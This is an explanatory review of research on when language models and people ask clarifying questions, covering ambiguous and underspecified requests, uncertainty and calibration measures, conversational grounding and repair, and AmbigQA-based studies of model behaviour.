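# Do Language Models Ask When They Should? Uncertainty and Clarification in Models and People

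## What can be unclear, and what can one do about it?

The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers. Sterling Holloway voiced the python Kaa in Disney's 1967 animated film, and Scarlett Johansson voiced Kaa in the 2016 remake. A listener can name one actor, name both, or ask which film the speaker means. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the same options whenever a request leaves out something the reply depends on. A clarifying question is one put to the person who made the request, to find out what they meant or to get information the task needs. Researchers study when people and models ask such questions, and whether they ask at the right moments.

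*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jungle Book question as its running example, which helps to separate three kinds of uncertainty. The answerer may not know what the speaker means, in this case which film. The answerer may know that the speaker means the 1967 film but be unsure of the facts, having forgotten the cast. Or the answerer may know both the film and the actor but not the speaker's purpose, since the speaker may want a name for a crossword, a full credit, or help finding a recording of the snake's song.

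These call for different remedies. A cast list shows who voiced Kaa, and asking the speaker would be pointless because that is what they want to know. Asking can help establish which film the speaker has in mind, which a cast list does not show. But sometimes the speaker cannot say, for instance if they half remember a scene and do not know that there are two films.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between an unclear task, missing context and a lack of knowledge in chatbots. They contrast these with an older division in statistics between epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. In conversation that division isn't fixed, because which label fits depends on what the model may do next. If the model has to reply at once, its doubt about the film is irreducible, but if it may ask,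 one short answer removes the doubt.

### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different responses. An underspecified request omits information that the answerer needs to carry it out as the person wants. For example, "Send the contract to Anna's new address" has one reading, but nobody can act on it without the address. The difference matters in practice because an answerer can list the readings of an ambiguous request and, if there are only a few, respond to all of them, but listing readings doesn't supply missing information such as Anna's address. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents (models that act through tools over many steps) on long tasks, makes much the same distinction.

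Usage varies, though. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats words with several possible meanings or referents as one type of underspecification. The Jungle Book question can also be seen as underspecified, with the year as the missing detail.

As a result, counts of unclear requests vary widely. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. It labeled only 1.87% "ambiguous" ("What is a transformer?"), but 18.27% "incomplete" ("What is the best team in the league?"). Kirchhof and colleagues, by contrast, cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous. Their example is the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which depends on the country. Some of the gap must come from the different queries, but different definitions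 probably account for much of it. A determined reader can find a second meaning in most short questions, though often one that hardly anybody would intend.

Malaviya and colleagues counted how often each label applied to queries, which could have more than one. The most common by far was "open-ended", at 76.17%. Their example is a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs. The wording is clear enough, but it leaves open how long the summary should be, what level it should be written at, and what it will be used for.

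### The possible responses

Seven responses cover most of what a person or a model can do with the Jungle Book question.

| Response | Applied to the question | What it leaves to the asker |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Sterling Holloway." | Noticing, unaided, that there is another film |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film." | Correcting the assumption if it is wrong |
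| Give every reading | "Sterling Holloway in 1967, Scarlett Johansson in 2016." | Picking the film |
| Hedge | "Probably Sterling Holloway." | Working out what the doubt is about |
| Look it up | Search for the cast, then reply | Waiting, and perhaps still saying which film |
| Ask | "The 1967 film or the 2016 one?" | Replying before getting anything |
| Abstain | "I don't know who voiced the snake." | Finding out elsewhere |

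A hedge is easy to confuse with a stated assumption. If a model answers with "probably", the asker cannot tell whether it is unsure of the film or of the cast. "If you mean the 1967 film" shows that the doubt is about the film, and the asker can settle it in a few words. A search will confirm the cast and may reveal the second film, but the model still cannot tell which one the asker means unless something earlier in the conversation indicates it.

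These responses can be combined. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists nearly the same options and permits any mixture of them, such as making a first attempt and asking a question. This describes the October 2025 version; OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Kirchhof and colleagues describe what happens when a model relies on only one response. It may ask so many questions that the user loses interest, overwhelm the user with an answer that covers every possibility, or base its answer on assumptions the user never sees. Hidden assumptions are the hardest of these problems for the user to detect, because the answer looks exactly like a good one.

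### Where a model's uncertainty shows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Many recent models first write out their reasoning in the same way. A model therefore produces a clarifying question by the same process as an answer, with no separate step to test whether the request was clear.

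Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty from three sources. One is the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token name with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95 gets about 0.51. Long answers score low just because they are long, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.80 here.

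Repeated sampling is another way to measure a model's uncertainty. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different answers. If the model answers "Holloway" in six of ten runs and "Johansson" in the other four, it is clearly uncertain. This method works even when a company does not disclose token probabilities, but it requires running the model ten times.

The last reading is confidence stated in words, such as "I am 80% sure", which the model generates like any other text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users rely on this signal, along with hedges and refusals.

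The three readings can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on a hard ten-choice exam, using weak models that got 16–29% of the questions right. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence in the token probabilities. Earlier comparisons disagree about which reading is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the best one can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one small model on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between samples tracked correctness with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect), against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability that the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer. The differences between these figures mean little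 with so few questions, but all three are low, and none of the signals was reliable enough on its own to decide when the model should abstain.

A single number also makes it hard to decide whether to ask, because it mixes doubt about the request with doubt about the facts. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the speaker means the 1967 film and, for that film, a 95% chance that Holloway voiced the snake. The probability of the answer "Holloway" is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Another model might be certain that the speaker means the 1967 film but only 57% sure that Holloway voiced the snake. Both models give "Holloway" the same probability, but the first should ask a clarifying question and the second should search. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tries to separate the two kinds of doubt by having the model report, at each step of a task, one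 number for its confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request seems.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated speaker gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

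ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Say a model gives 100 answers. It puts 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It puts 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

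Confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. This model got 69 of 100 answers right. If it had attached "69% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but readers could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Calibration also depends on each answer being simply right or wrong. A model that replies "Sterling Holloway, 95% sure" may be perfectly calibrated about the 1967 film, but if half the people who ask mean the 2016 film, the answer is right for only half of them. Tests that use only clear questions will not reveal this problem.

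### When one should ask

Roughly, a person or a model should ask when the expected harm of guessing exceeds the burden of the question. The expected harm depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Naming the wrong actor does little harm over dinner, but a question is worthwhile if the person is about to print 500 programmes for a film screening. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea as expected regret, which is how much one stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise starts from the improvement that an answer makes possible. Over-asking means asking when the answer is not worth the burden of the question, and under-asking means failing to ask when it is.

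OpenAI says its models should make the same trade-off, weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience to the user, and gives two similar-looking examples. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch; OpenAI considers it a mistake to ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which of three teams they mean or cover all three, unless it already knows which one the user follows. One plausible reason for the difference is that "Rochester" has a clear default meaning and "the Giants" does not.

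Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it can supply no valid answer, answer if it can supply exactly one, and ask if it can supply two or more. A model that knows only the 2016 film would then reply "Scarlett Johansson", and one that knows both casts would ask. The rule correctly allows for two models having different options for the same question, but it is less convincing as a guide to asking because it ignores the time and effort a question takes. A model that knows both casts can give both in one line, which is better for most askers than a question. A model that knows there are two films but remembers only one cast can still say which film its answer is about. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes readings that a model recognises but cannot answer.

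### What a test can measure

A test can count a model's clarifying questions, judge their timing or judge their content. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts them, sorting replies by whether the model asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Matsnev scores timing on task sets in which half the tasks lack a necessary detail. Precision is the share of the tasks the model asked about that were underspecified, and recall is the share of the underspecified tasks that it asked about.

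These measures can rank the same assistants differently. Suppose three imaginary assistants each receive the same 100 requests, 50 of which are unclear. The random assistant asks about 50 requests chosen at random and catches 25 of the unclear ones, so its precision and recall are both 50%. The vague assistant asks about exactly the 50 unclear requests, but its only question is "Could you tell me more?" The sparing assistant asks about just ten of the unclear requests, each time naming the detail that matters. The random and vague assistants tie on the number of questions, the vague one scores best on timing, and the sparing one scores best on content.

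The label "abstention" can also cover different kinds of response. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer outright, counts both clarifying questions and answers that cover every reading as abstentions. "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016" therefore counts as an abstention, even though it gives the asker the answer for each reading. Noticing a problem is also different from acting on it, and Su and Cardie test the two separately in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026).

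A model that writes good clarifying questions doesn't necessarily ask them when it should. Malaviya and colleagues had models write follow-up questions for unclear queries, and human judges found about 76% of a sample important. But the models wrote the questions on instruction, and a panel of models discarded those it found unimportant before the judges saw any, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would have asked unprompted.

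## How do people ask, check and hedge, and how often do they fail to?

In a recorded English conversation, Alan asks Barbara, "do you and your husband have a car?" She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that Alan succeeded in asking his question only once he and Barbara both believed that she had understood him. Grounding is their term for the work that partners in conversation do together to make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Barbara's clarifying question is one tool for doing this.

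### Grounding

Clark and Brennan divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. People usually want positive evidence, not just an absence of complaints. A listener may nod, say "uh huh" or keep paying attention, but a fitting next turn is more informative, because an answer shows how the listener took the question. In Clark and Brennan's example from the Marx Brothers, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She sees at once what went wrong and rephrases. Answering can therefore serve as a check, often one that takes little effort, but only if the answer would reveal a misreading, which a reply like "Sterling Holloway" would not.

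How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's "grounding criterion" is the point at which both partners believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Callers to British directory enquiries needed every digit, and they repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Such checking would be out of place in gossip. Partners can also set different criteria. A father may keep checking whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied.

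People in conversation also try to minimise their combined effort, which *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) calls the principle of least collaborative effort. The paper proposed this to replace an older principle, that speakers make as little effort as they can while still producing something the listener will readily understand. The older principle cannot easily explain why speakers say things they know to be inadequate, such as "what's-his-name". Under the newer principle, a speaker who can't recall a name, or can't tell which description the listener will recognise, may save both of them time by offering a rough version and letting the listener help. By this reasoning, an underspecified request is often sensible, as long as the listener will ask.

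Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied the process in eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, and each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven geometric pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a particular order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. On the first round one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the sixth called it just "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first round and 8 on the last.

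The matchers' questions fell even faster. In the first round, they asked the director to say more about 36% of the figures, and for 37% they asked the director to confirm a detail they had suggested themselves, such as "kind of standing up?" By the last round, about 25 minutes later, the same people doing the same task asked these questions for only 3% and 2% of the figures. They misplaced only 2% of the cards overall. A rate of asking therefore means little unless we know what the partners have already agreed on.

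The medium also matters, because it changes how much effort each technique takes. Face to face, a well-timed "okay" takes almost none. Clark and Brennan point out that when two people type to each other, an "okay" can interrupt, typing is slower than talking, and handing over the turn is more trouble, so people try to do more within each turn. Someone writing an email has time to make the message clear, but can't see the reader look puzzled and stop to explain. Clark and Brennan predicted that people using such media would avoid relying on others to repair misunderstandings. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) fits that prediction only partly, since it found that users often start repairs but also often leave them unfinished.

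### Repair

Repair is how speakers and listeners fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose the term over "correction" because people on their tapes often repaired speech that contained no audible mistake, for example while searching for a name. They also distinguished starting a repair from completing it. A listener who asks "Who?" starts a repair, and the speaker completes it by giving the name.

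Listeners usually don't need to ask, because speakers fix most of their own problems in the middle of a turn or just after it. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that listeners hold back to let them do this, rarely interrupting to start a repair and often waiting a moment past the end of the turn. In one recording, someone complains that "they stopped me from selling cigarettes". A full second passes before a friend asks, "From selling cigarettes?", and the speaker changes "selling" to "buying". Listeners ask in this way even when they plainly know the right word, so a person's clarifying question is sometimes a tactful correction. Some errors also go unrepaired.

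Schegloff and colleagues ordered the forms of listeners' requests by how well each one locates the trouble. The table shows each form as a response to a remark from another recording, that Sibbie's sister had given birth to a boy. The listener actually asked "Who?", and the other requests are made up.

| Form | Example | What the speaker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Something went wrong |
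| Question word | "Who?" | The trouble is with the person |
| Partial repeat with a question word | "Sibbie's who?" | The listener caught "Sibbie's" but not the next word |
| Partial repeat | "Sibbie's sister?" | These are the words to confirm or explain |
| Possible understanding | "You mean the one in Leeds?" | The listener has a guess, and this is it |

Listeners prefer to make more specific clarification requests when they can. For example, one listener heard that a visitor would stay until Monday, began to repeat the phrase, stopped after "til", and asked instead whether the visitor meant a week from tomorrow.

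*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports much the same system for clearing up misunderstandings in 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. Speakers and signers used three types of request: open requests ("Huh?"), requests about a particular part ("Who?"), and offers of an interpretation to confirm ("You mean the red one?"). The open type seems to be especially widespread. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* (Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield, 2013) lists 31 languages that have a similar-sounding word for "huh?"

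People in all 12 languages tended to make the most specific request they could, even though "Huh?" is short and leaves nearly all the work to the speaker. Under ordinary conditions, an estimated 39% of requests were open ones like "Huh?". That rose to 78% if there had been noise during the utterance, and to 76% if people had talked over each other or the listener had been busy with something else. People seem to fall back on "Huh?" largely when they caught too little to ask anything more specific. By this standard, "Could you tell me more?" is a poor question from anyone who already knows which detail is missing. Clarifying was also quick, since a request and its reply together were, on average, about as long as the utterance they repaired.

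### How often people ask

Dingemanse and colleagues counted 2,053 requests for clarification in 48.5 hours of conversation, or one every 1.4 minutes. They recorded families and friends talking informally, often while eating, cooking or playing games. They counted every time a listener signaled trouble, whether the listener had missed a word or couldn't tell whom it referred to.

Other studies have counted clarification requests in transcripts. *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001) used 200-turn stretches from 59 transcripts in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The sample includes everyday conversation, lessons, lectures and business meetings. *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues* (Rodríguez and Schlangen, 2004) used 22 conversations in which one person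 told another how to build a model plane. *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (Rieser and Moore, 2005) used 31 telephone calls between customers and a travel agent, and compared all three collections.

| Count | Talk | Requests | Share of turns | Requests per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purver and colleagues | Everyday and institutional, British | 418 | 3.9% | 2.8 |
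| Rieser and Moore | Travel bookings by phone | 98 | 4.6% | 5.1 |
| Rodríguez and Schlangen | Building a model plane, German | 230 | 5.8% | 6.4 |

The 418 requests and the 3.9% are Rieser and Moore's figures for the British data. Purver and colleagues divided by sentences instead, and reported just under 4% for everyday conversation and just under 3% for the whole sample. The three rates per turn are fairly close, but the British speakers took longer turns. Per word, the rate in the two practical tasks is roughly twice the British one (last column, calculated from the published word counts).

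This makes sense if people ask more when a misunderstanding would cause problems. Rieser and Moore describe the speakers in the two tasks as more cautious but also efficient. In the travel calls, 73.5% of clarification requests were attempts to confirm a guess, compared with 61.7% in the model plane task and 46.6% in the British sample. If a customer gave a date without a month, the agent would suggest the most plausible month, and the customer could just say "yes". People also left fewer requests unanswered in the two tasks, 6.1% and 8.7% compared with 17% in the British sample. Poor recordings and group conversations may explain part of that gap.

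Much human asking is not about meaning, however. In the travel calls, 31% of the requests concerned hearing, and another 40% concerned what a phrase such as "the fifth" referred to. In the model-plane conversations, where the speakers shared a view of the work, about 12% concerned hearing and about half concerned reference. In *Speaking through a noisy channel*, Schlangen and Fernández (2007) replaced around a tenth of one speaker's signal with noise and found more requests of a form that earlier researchers had linked to trouble in hearing. Since a model that reads typed text has no such trouble, the travel-call rate without hearing requests is probably fairer to compare with a chatbot's. Excluding them would lower the rate from 4.6% of turns to about 3.2%.

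More importantly, all these counts cover only the questions that listeners asked. The researchers had no way to count the utterances that listeners should have queried but didn't, so the rates don't measure how often people fail to ask when they should.

### How speakers show doubt

People who answer without asking for clarification can still show doubt openly, with hedges such as "I guess". Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers also use "uh" and "um" as signals, to comment on their own delays. Stanford Magazine's *Explaining the Uh Pauses in Speech* gives the average delay as 2.65 seconds after "uh" and 8.83 seconds after "um".

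*On the Course of Answering Questions* (Smith and Clark, 1993) tested whether such signals track what people know. Smith and Clark asked 25 people 40 factual questions in conversation. Afterwards each person rated their "feeling of knowing" for each question, meaning how strongly they felt they knew the answer even if they hadn't produced it, and then took a recognition test. The weaker the feeling, the longer people had taken to answer and the more often they had hedged, used a filler or spoken with the rising tone of a question. But when people couldn't answer, they said "I don't know" faster the weaker the feeling was.

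Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, found that listeners use delay and intonation to judge whether a speaker knows the answer. They first repeated Smith and Clark's test with new speakers, then played the spoken replies to listeners, who rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners trusted an answer less if it came late or with a rising tone, but they thought a speaker who said "I don't know" was more likely to know the answer if that reply came late. In a further experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that replies came after either one second or five. The ratings shifted in the same directions, and they shifted more when the pause contained a filler than when it was silent. However, listeners didn't distinguish between "uh" and "um", despite the difference in the delays.

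People are therefore fairly good at hearing how sure someone is. But the experiments used factual questions with a clear meaning, so they don't establish that a listener can tell from an "um" whether the speaker is unsure of the answer or of what the question means. Typed text also lacks tone of voice, and a pause before a typed reply could have many causes, so readers have to rely mostly on the wording of the hedge.

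### From doubt to finding out

Doubt also helps the person who feels it if it prompts them to find out more. It is hard to show that doubt is the cause, because people who feel unsure are usually also more likely to be wrong, and either could explain why they look for help. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated the two. Participants judged whether a set of coloured shapes was, on average, more red or more blue. This is harder when the average is closer to the midpoint or when the individual shapes vary more. The experimenters adjusted the two versions until participants were right equally often on both, but participants still felt less confident about the more varied shapes.

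When participants could choose to see more evidence before deciding, they did so more often for the varied shapes, even though they were no less accurate on them. Each experiment had only 20 participants, but the team repeated the result in a preregistered follow-up. Confidence, and not only accuracy, guided people's search. A weakness of relying on confidence is that someone who is confidently wrong won't look further.

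### The reference interview

Librarians are trained to conduct reference interviews, short conversations to find out what a visitor needs before searching for it. For instance, a visitor might ask for the medical section when she wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, explained why opening questions are poor guides to what people need. A person starts with a vague sense that something is missing, turns it into a rough description, then into a proper question, and finally into a request they think the library can handle. The request the librarian hears may leave out most of the information that would help.

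The librarian's job is to work back from the visitor's request to the need behind it. Librarians are usually trained to start with open questions, such as "What would you like to know about it?" The librarian then restates the request for the visitor to confirm, narrows it with more specific questions, and checks at the end that the visitor has what they came for. In *Neutral Questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) advised librarians to ask what situation led to the request and how the visitor hopes to use the answer, rather than guess.

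This reverses the preference in everyday talk, where the best request is the most specific one. The listener's knowledge explains the difference. Friends share enough history to guess well, and the agent in the travel calls knew the few details that any booking requires, but a librarian facing a stranger has neither advantage. If the librarian makes a specific guess too early, the visitor may politely accept it even though it is only close to what they want.

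Even professional librarians often skip the reference interview. In *Has the Internet Changed Anything in Reference?*, Ross and Nilsen (2000) used reports by library-school students who had taken their own questions to reference desks. The librarian conducted a reference interview in only about half of the visits.

### When people do not ask

Ordinary people also miss chances to clarify, sometimes because they don't realize anything is unclear. The best measurements of the effects come from survey interviews. In standard practice, interviewers read each question exactly as written and leave its interpretation to respondents, even those who ask what a word means. This is supposed to make the answers comparable. *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared this practice with a conversational style, in which interviewers could explain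 what a question meant whether or not the respondent asked.

Their 43 respondents answered questions from US government surveys on behalf of fictional people, using documents such as receipts, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether the person had bought household furniture. A receipt for an end table needed no clarification, but a floor lamp was a complicated case because the official definition of furniture excludes lamps, so the right answer was no. Respondents got nearly all the easy cases right in both standard and conversational interviews. On the complicated ones, they were right 28% of the time in standard interviews and 87% in conversational ones. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

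The 28% doesn't cleanly measure reluctance to ask, since respondents in the standard interviews would have learned nothing by asking. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes a later experiment that tests this more directly. Respondents did better when the interviewer could volunteer explanations than when the interviewer had to wait for a request. This is probably because someone who thinks of a lamp as furniture has no doubt about it and so doesn't ask.

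The person who made the request may also fail to notice a misunderstanding. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked speakers to convey one particular meaning of ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". The speakers thought that listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. Knowing what one means makes a sentence sound clearer than it is. If the listener has also settled on the wrong reading without doubting it, neither person has a reason to clarify.

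At other times people know that they are confused and keep quiet anyway. Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, estimated that students ask about 240 times as many questions in one-to-one tutoring as in a classroom. Much of the difference arises because a class shares one teacher, but in a class of 30 an equal share of the teacher's time would explain only a 30-fold difference, which leaves a factor of eight. Some of the rest may be due to fear of looking slow in front of others, although tutors also invite questions in a way that lecturers do not. The number of questions students asked was not related to their results, but students who asked better questions tended to do better once they had got used to being tutored.

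*Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015) found that people avoid asking for advice because they expect to look incompetent. The people they might have asked mostly rated advice seekers as more competent, at least when the task was hard. People also overestimate how often others will turn them down. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008), participants asked strangers for favours such as filling in a questionnaire, and had expected to approach about twice as many people as they needed to. Asking for advice or a favour is different from asking what somebody meant, but a new employee who pretends to have understood an instruction is probably making the same mistake about what others will think.

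### People as a standard for models

Researchers have put people and models in the same position, using dialogues from the building game Minecraft and the guessing game Battleship, to see whether they ask alike. There is no single human rate for models to match. The tangram pairs asked about a large share of the figures in the first round and almost none in the last, and both rates were appropriate at the time. A model meeting a user for the first time is closer to the first round, or to the librarian's desk, than to a conversation between friends.

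Human behaviour is not always worth copying. A model that learned from transcripts when to ask would also learn from moments when people stayed quiet to avoid looking foolish, and it could not distinguish these from moments when no question was needed. It might also learn to wait for the speaker to notice a slip, which works in speech because the speaker can carry on talking, but achieves nothing once a user has sent a message.

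What people ask is a better guide for language models than how often they ask. Across 12 languages, people try to show what they have understood and to ask only about the rest, and in practical tasks their questions often need only a "yes" in reply. For deciding when to ask, Schober and Conrad's study design is more useful than any measure of how often people ask. They knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure how much clarification improved accuracy and how much it lengthened the interviews.

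## What do models do when a question has more than one meaning?

Much of the research on ambiguous questions uses AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, which Min and colleagues released in 2020. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every answer to each question. When they found several, they rewrote the question as separate questions with one answer each. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" became one question about the recording (Merry Clayton) and another about the tour (Lisa Fischer). *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) found that a version of GPT-3 could pick out ambiguous questions after seeing a few labeled examples, yet almost never asked about them. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reported much weaker recognition. Its dataset has about 12,000 queries covering eight kinds of ambiguity. ChatGPT, the best of five models, classified an average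 of 54.25% of a sample correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues made clear trivia questions ambiguous by removing a name or a detail, as in "Where in England was she born?", where the missing name is obvious. *CLAMBER* included harder material, such as instructions that conflict with their own examples, on which ChatGPT scored as low as 38%. Kuhn and colleagues also told GPT-3 to ask if a question was ambiguous, but it still rarely did, and its accuracy on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions rose only from 34% to 37.5%. When they had it classify each question first, and then prompted it to write a clarifying question for the ambiguous ones, accuracy reached about 54%. So GPT-3 could spot a missing name and ask about it, but seldom did either unless prompted for each step.

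### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested separately whether models recognize ambiguous questions and how they respond to them. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They tested ten models: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two versions of the open model Qwen. Each model first answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each one was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each reply in the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tests once with Wikipedia passages about the question and once without.

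The models nearly always answered. Ten models each received two kinds of question, with and without passages, for a total of 40 conditions. In 28 of these, more than 95% of replies contained an answer. The refusal rate was below 2% in every condition. The table compares how six of the models responded without passages. Its third column is 100% minus the published accuracy on clear questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
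|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o recognised four in five of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when told to answer them, it asked for clarification on only three of the 575. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was noticeably selective, and it asked for clarification on just 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one.

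Recognition was also weaker than the second column suggests, because most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished between the two kinds. GPT-4o labeled 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have only one meaning. If it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have requested needless clarification on most of the clear ones. The models did recognize ambiguity more often than they asked about it, but their judgments were less reliable than the phrase "knowing but not showing" suggests.

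However, some of these false alarms may have been correct. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) lists AmbigQA questions with doubtful labels. One is "What channel is the new show FBI on?" The annotators gave it a single answer, CBS, although the channel depends on the country. Another asks when the current queen of England took the throne, and its only listed answer is 1952. A model would lose a point for calling either question ambiguous, because the annotators had missed the ambiguity.

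Models also differed from people in the kinds of ambiguity they noticed. Su and Cardie compared each model's explanations with human ones on the questions that the model had correctly labeled ambiguous. The models too often said that two people or things shared a name and too rarely mentioned scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the asker might want a continent, a front or a single battle.

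### Why passages made models ask less

The few models that had asked for clarification did so even less often when given the Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages mainly as a sign that the question has an answer. GPT-4o's judgements fit this explanation. With the passages, it called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%, and 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%.

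But the models do seem to have used what the passages said about possible readings. With the passages, nine of the ten models showed a wider gap between how often they called ambiguous questions ambiguous and how often they called clear ones ambiguous. Sonnet's gap grew from 24 to 34 percentage points. This may be partly because the annotators had also worked from Wikipedia, so the models were seeing what the annotators had seen. Most of the models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but less likely to ask about either. A chatbot that searches the web before replying may well behave the same way, although Su and Cardie did not test one.

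### How far the result extends

Three features of the study limit what one can conclude from it. First, the judge model's labels were inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions without passages, the judge found no refusals or clarifying questions and an answer in 99.5% of replies, but it labeled only 93.4% as containing only an answer. By the judge's definitions, these two percentages should be equal. The error is probably in the last label, but the six-point discrepancy is a concern because it is larger than the highest asking rate, which is about 5%.

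The prompt also included an instruction to answer the question directly, which may have discouraged models from asking for clarification. Baan and colleagues gave six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,832 AmbigQA questions with nothing added, and the models still asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of them. The instruction therefore can't be the main reason models so rarely ask. Later research on the models' training suggests other reasons.

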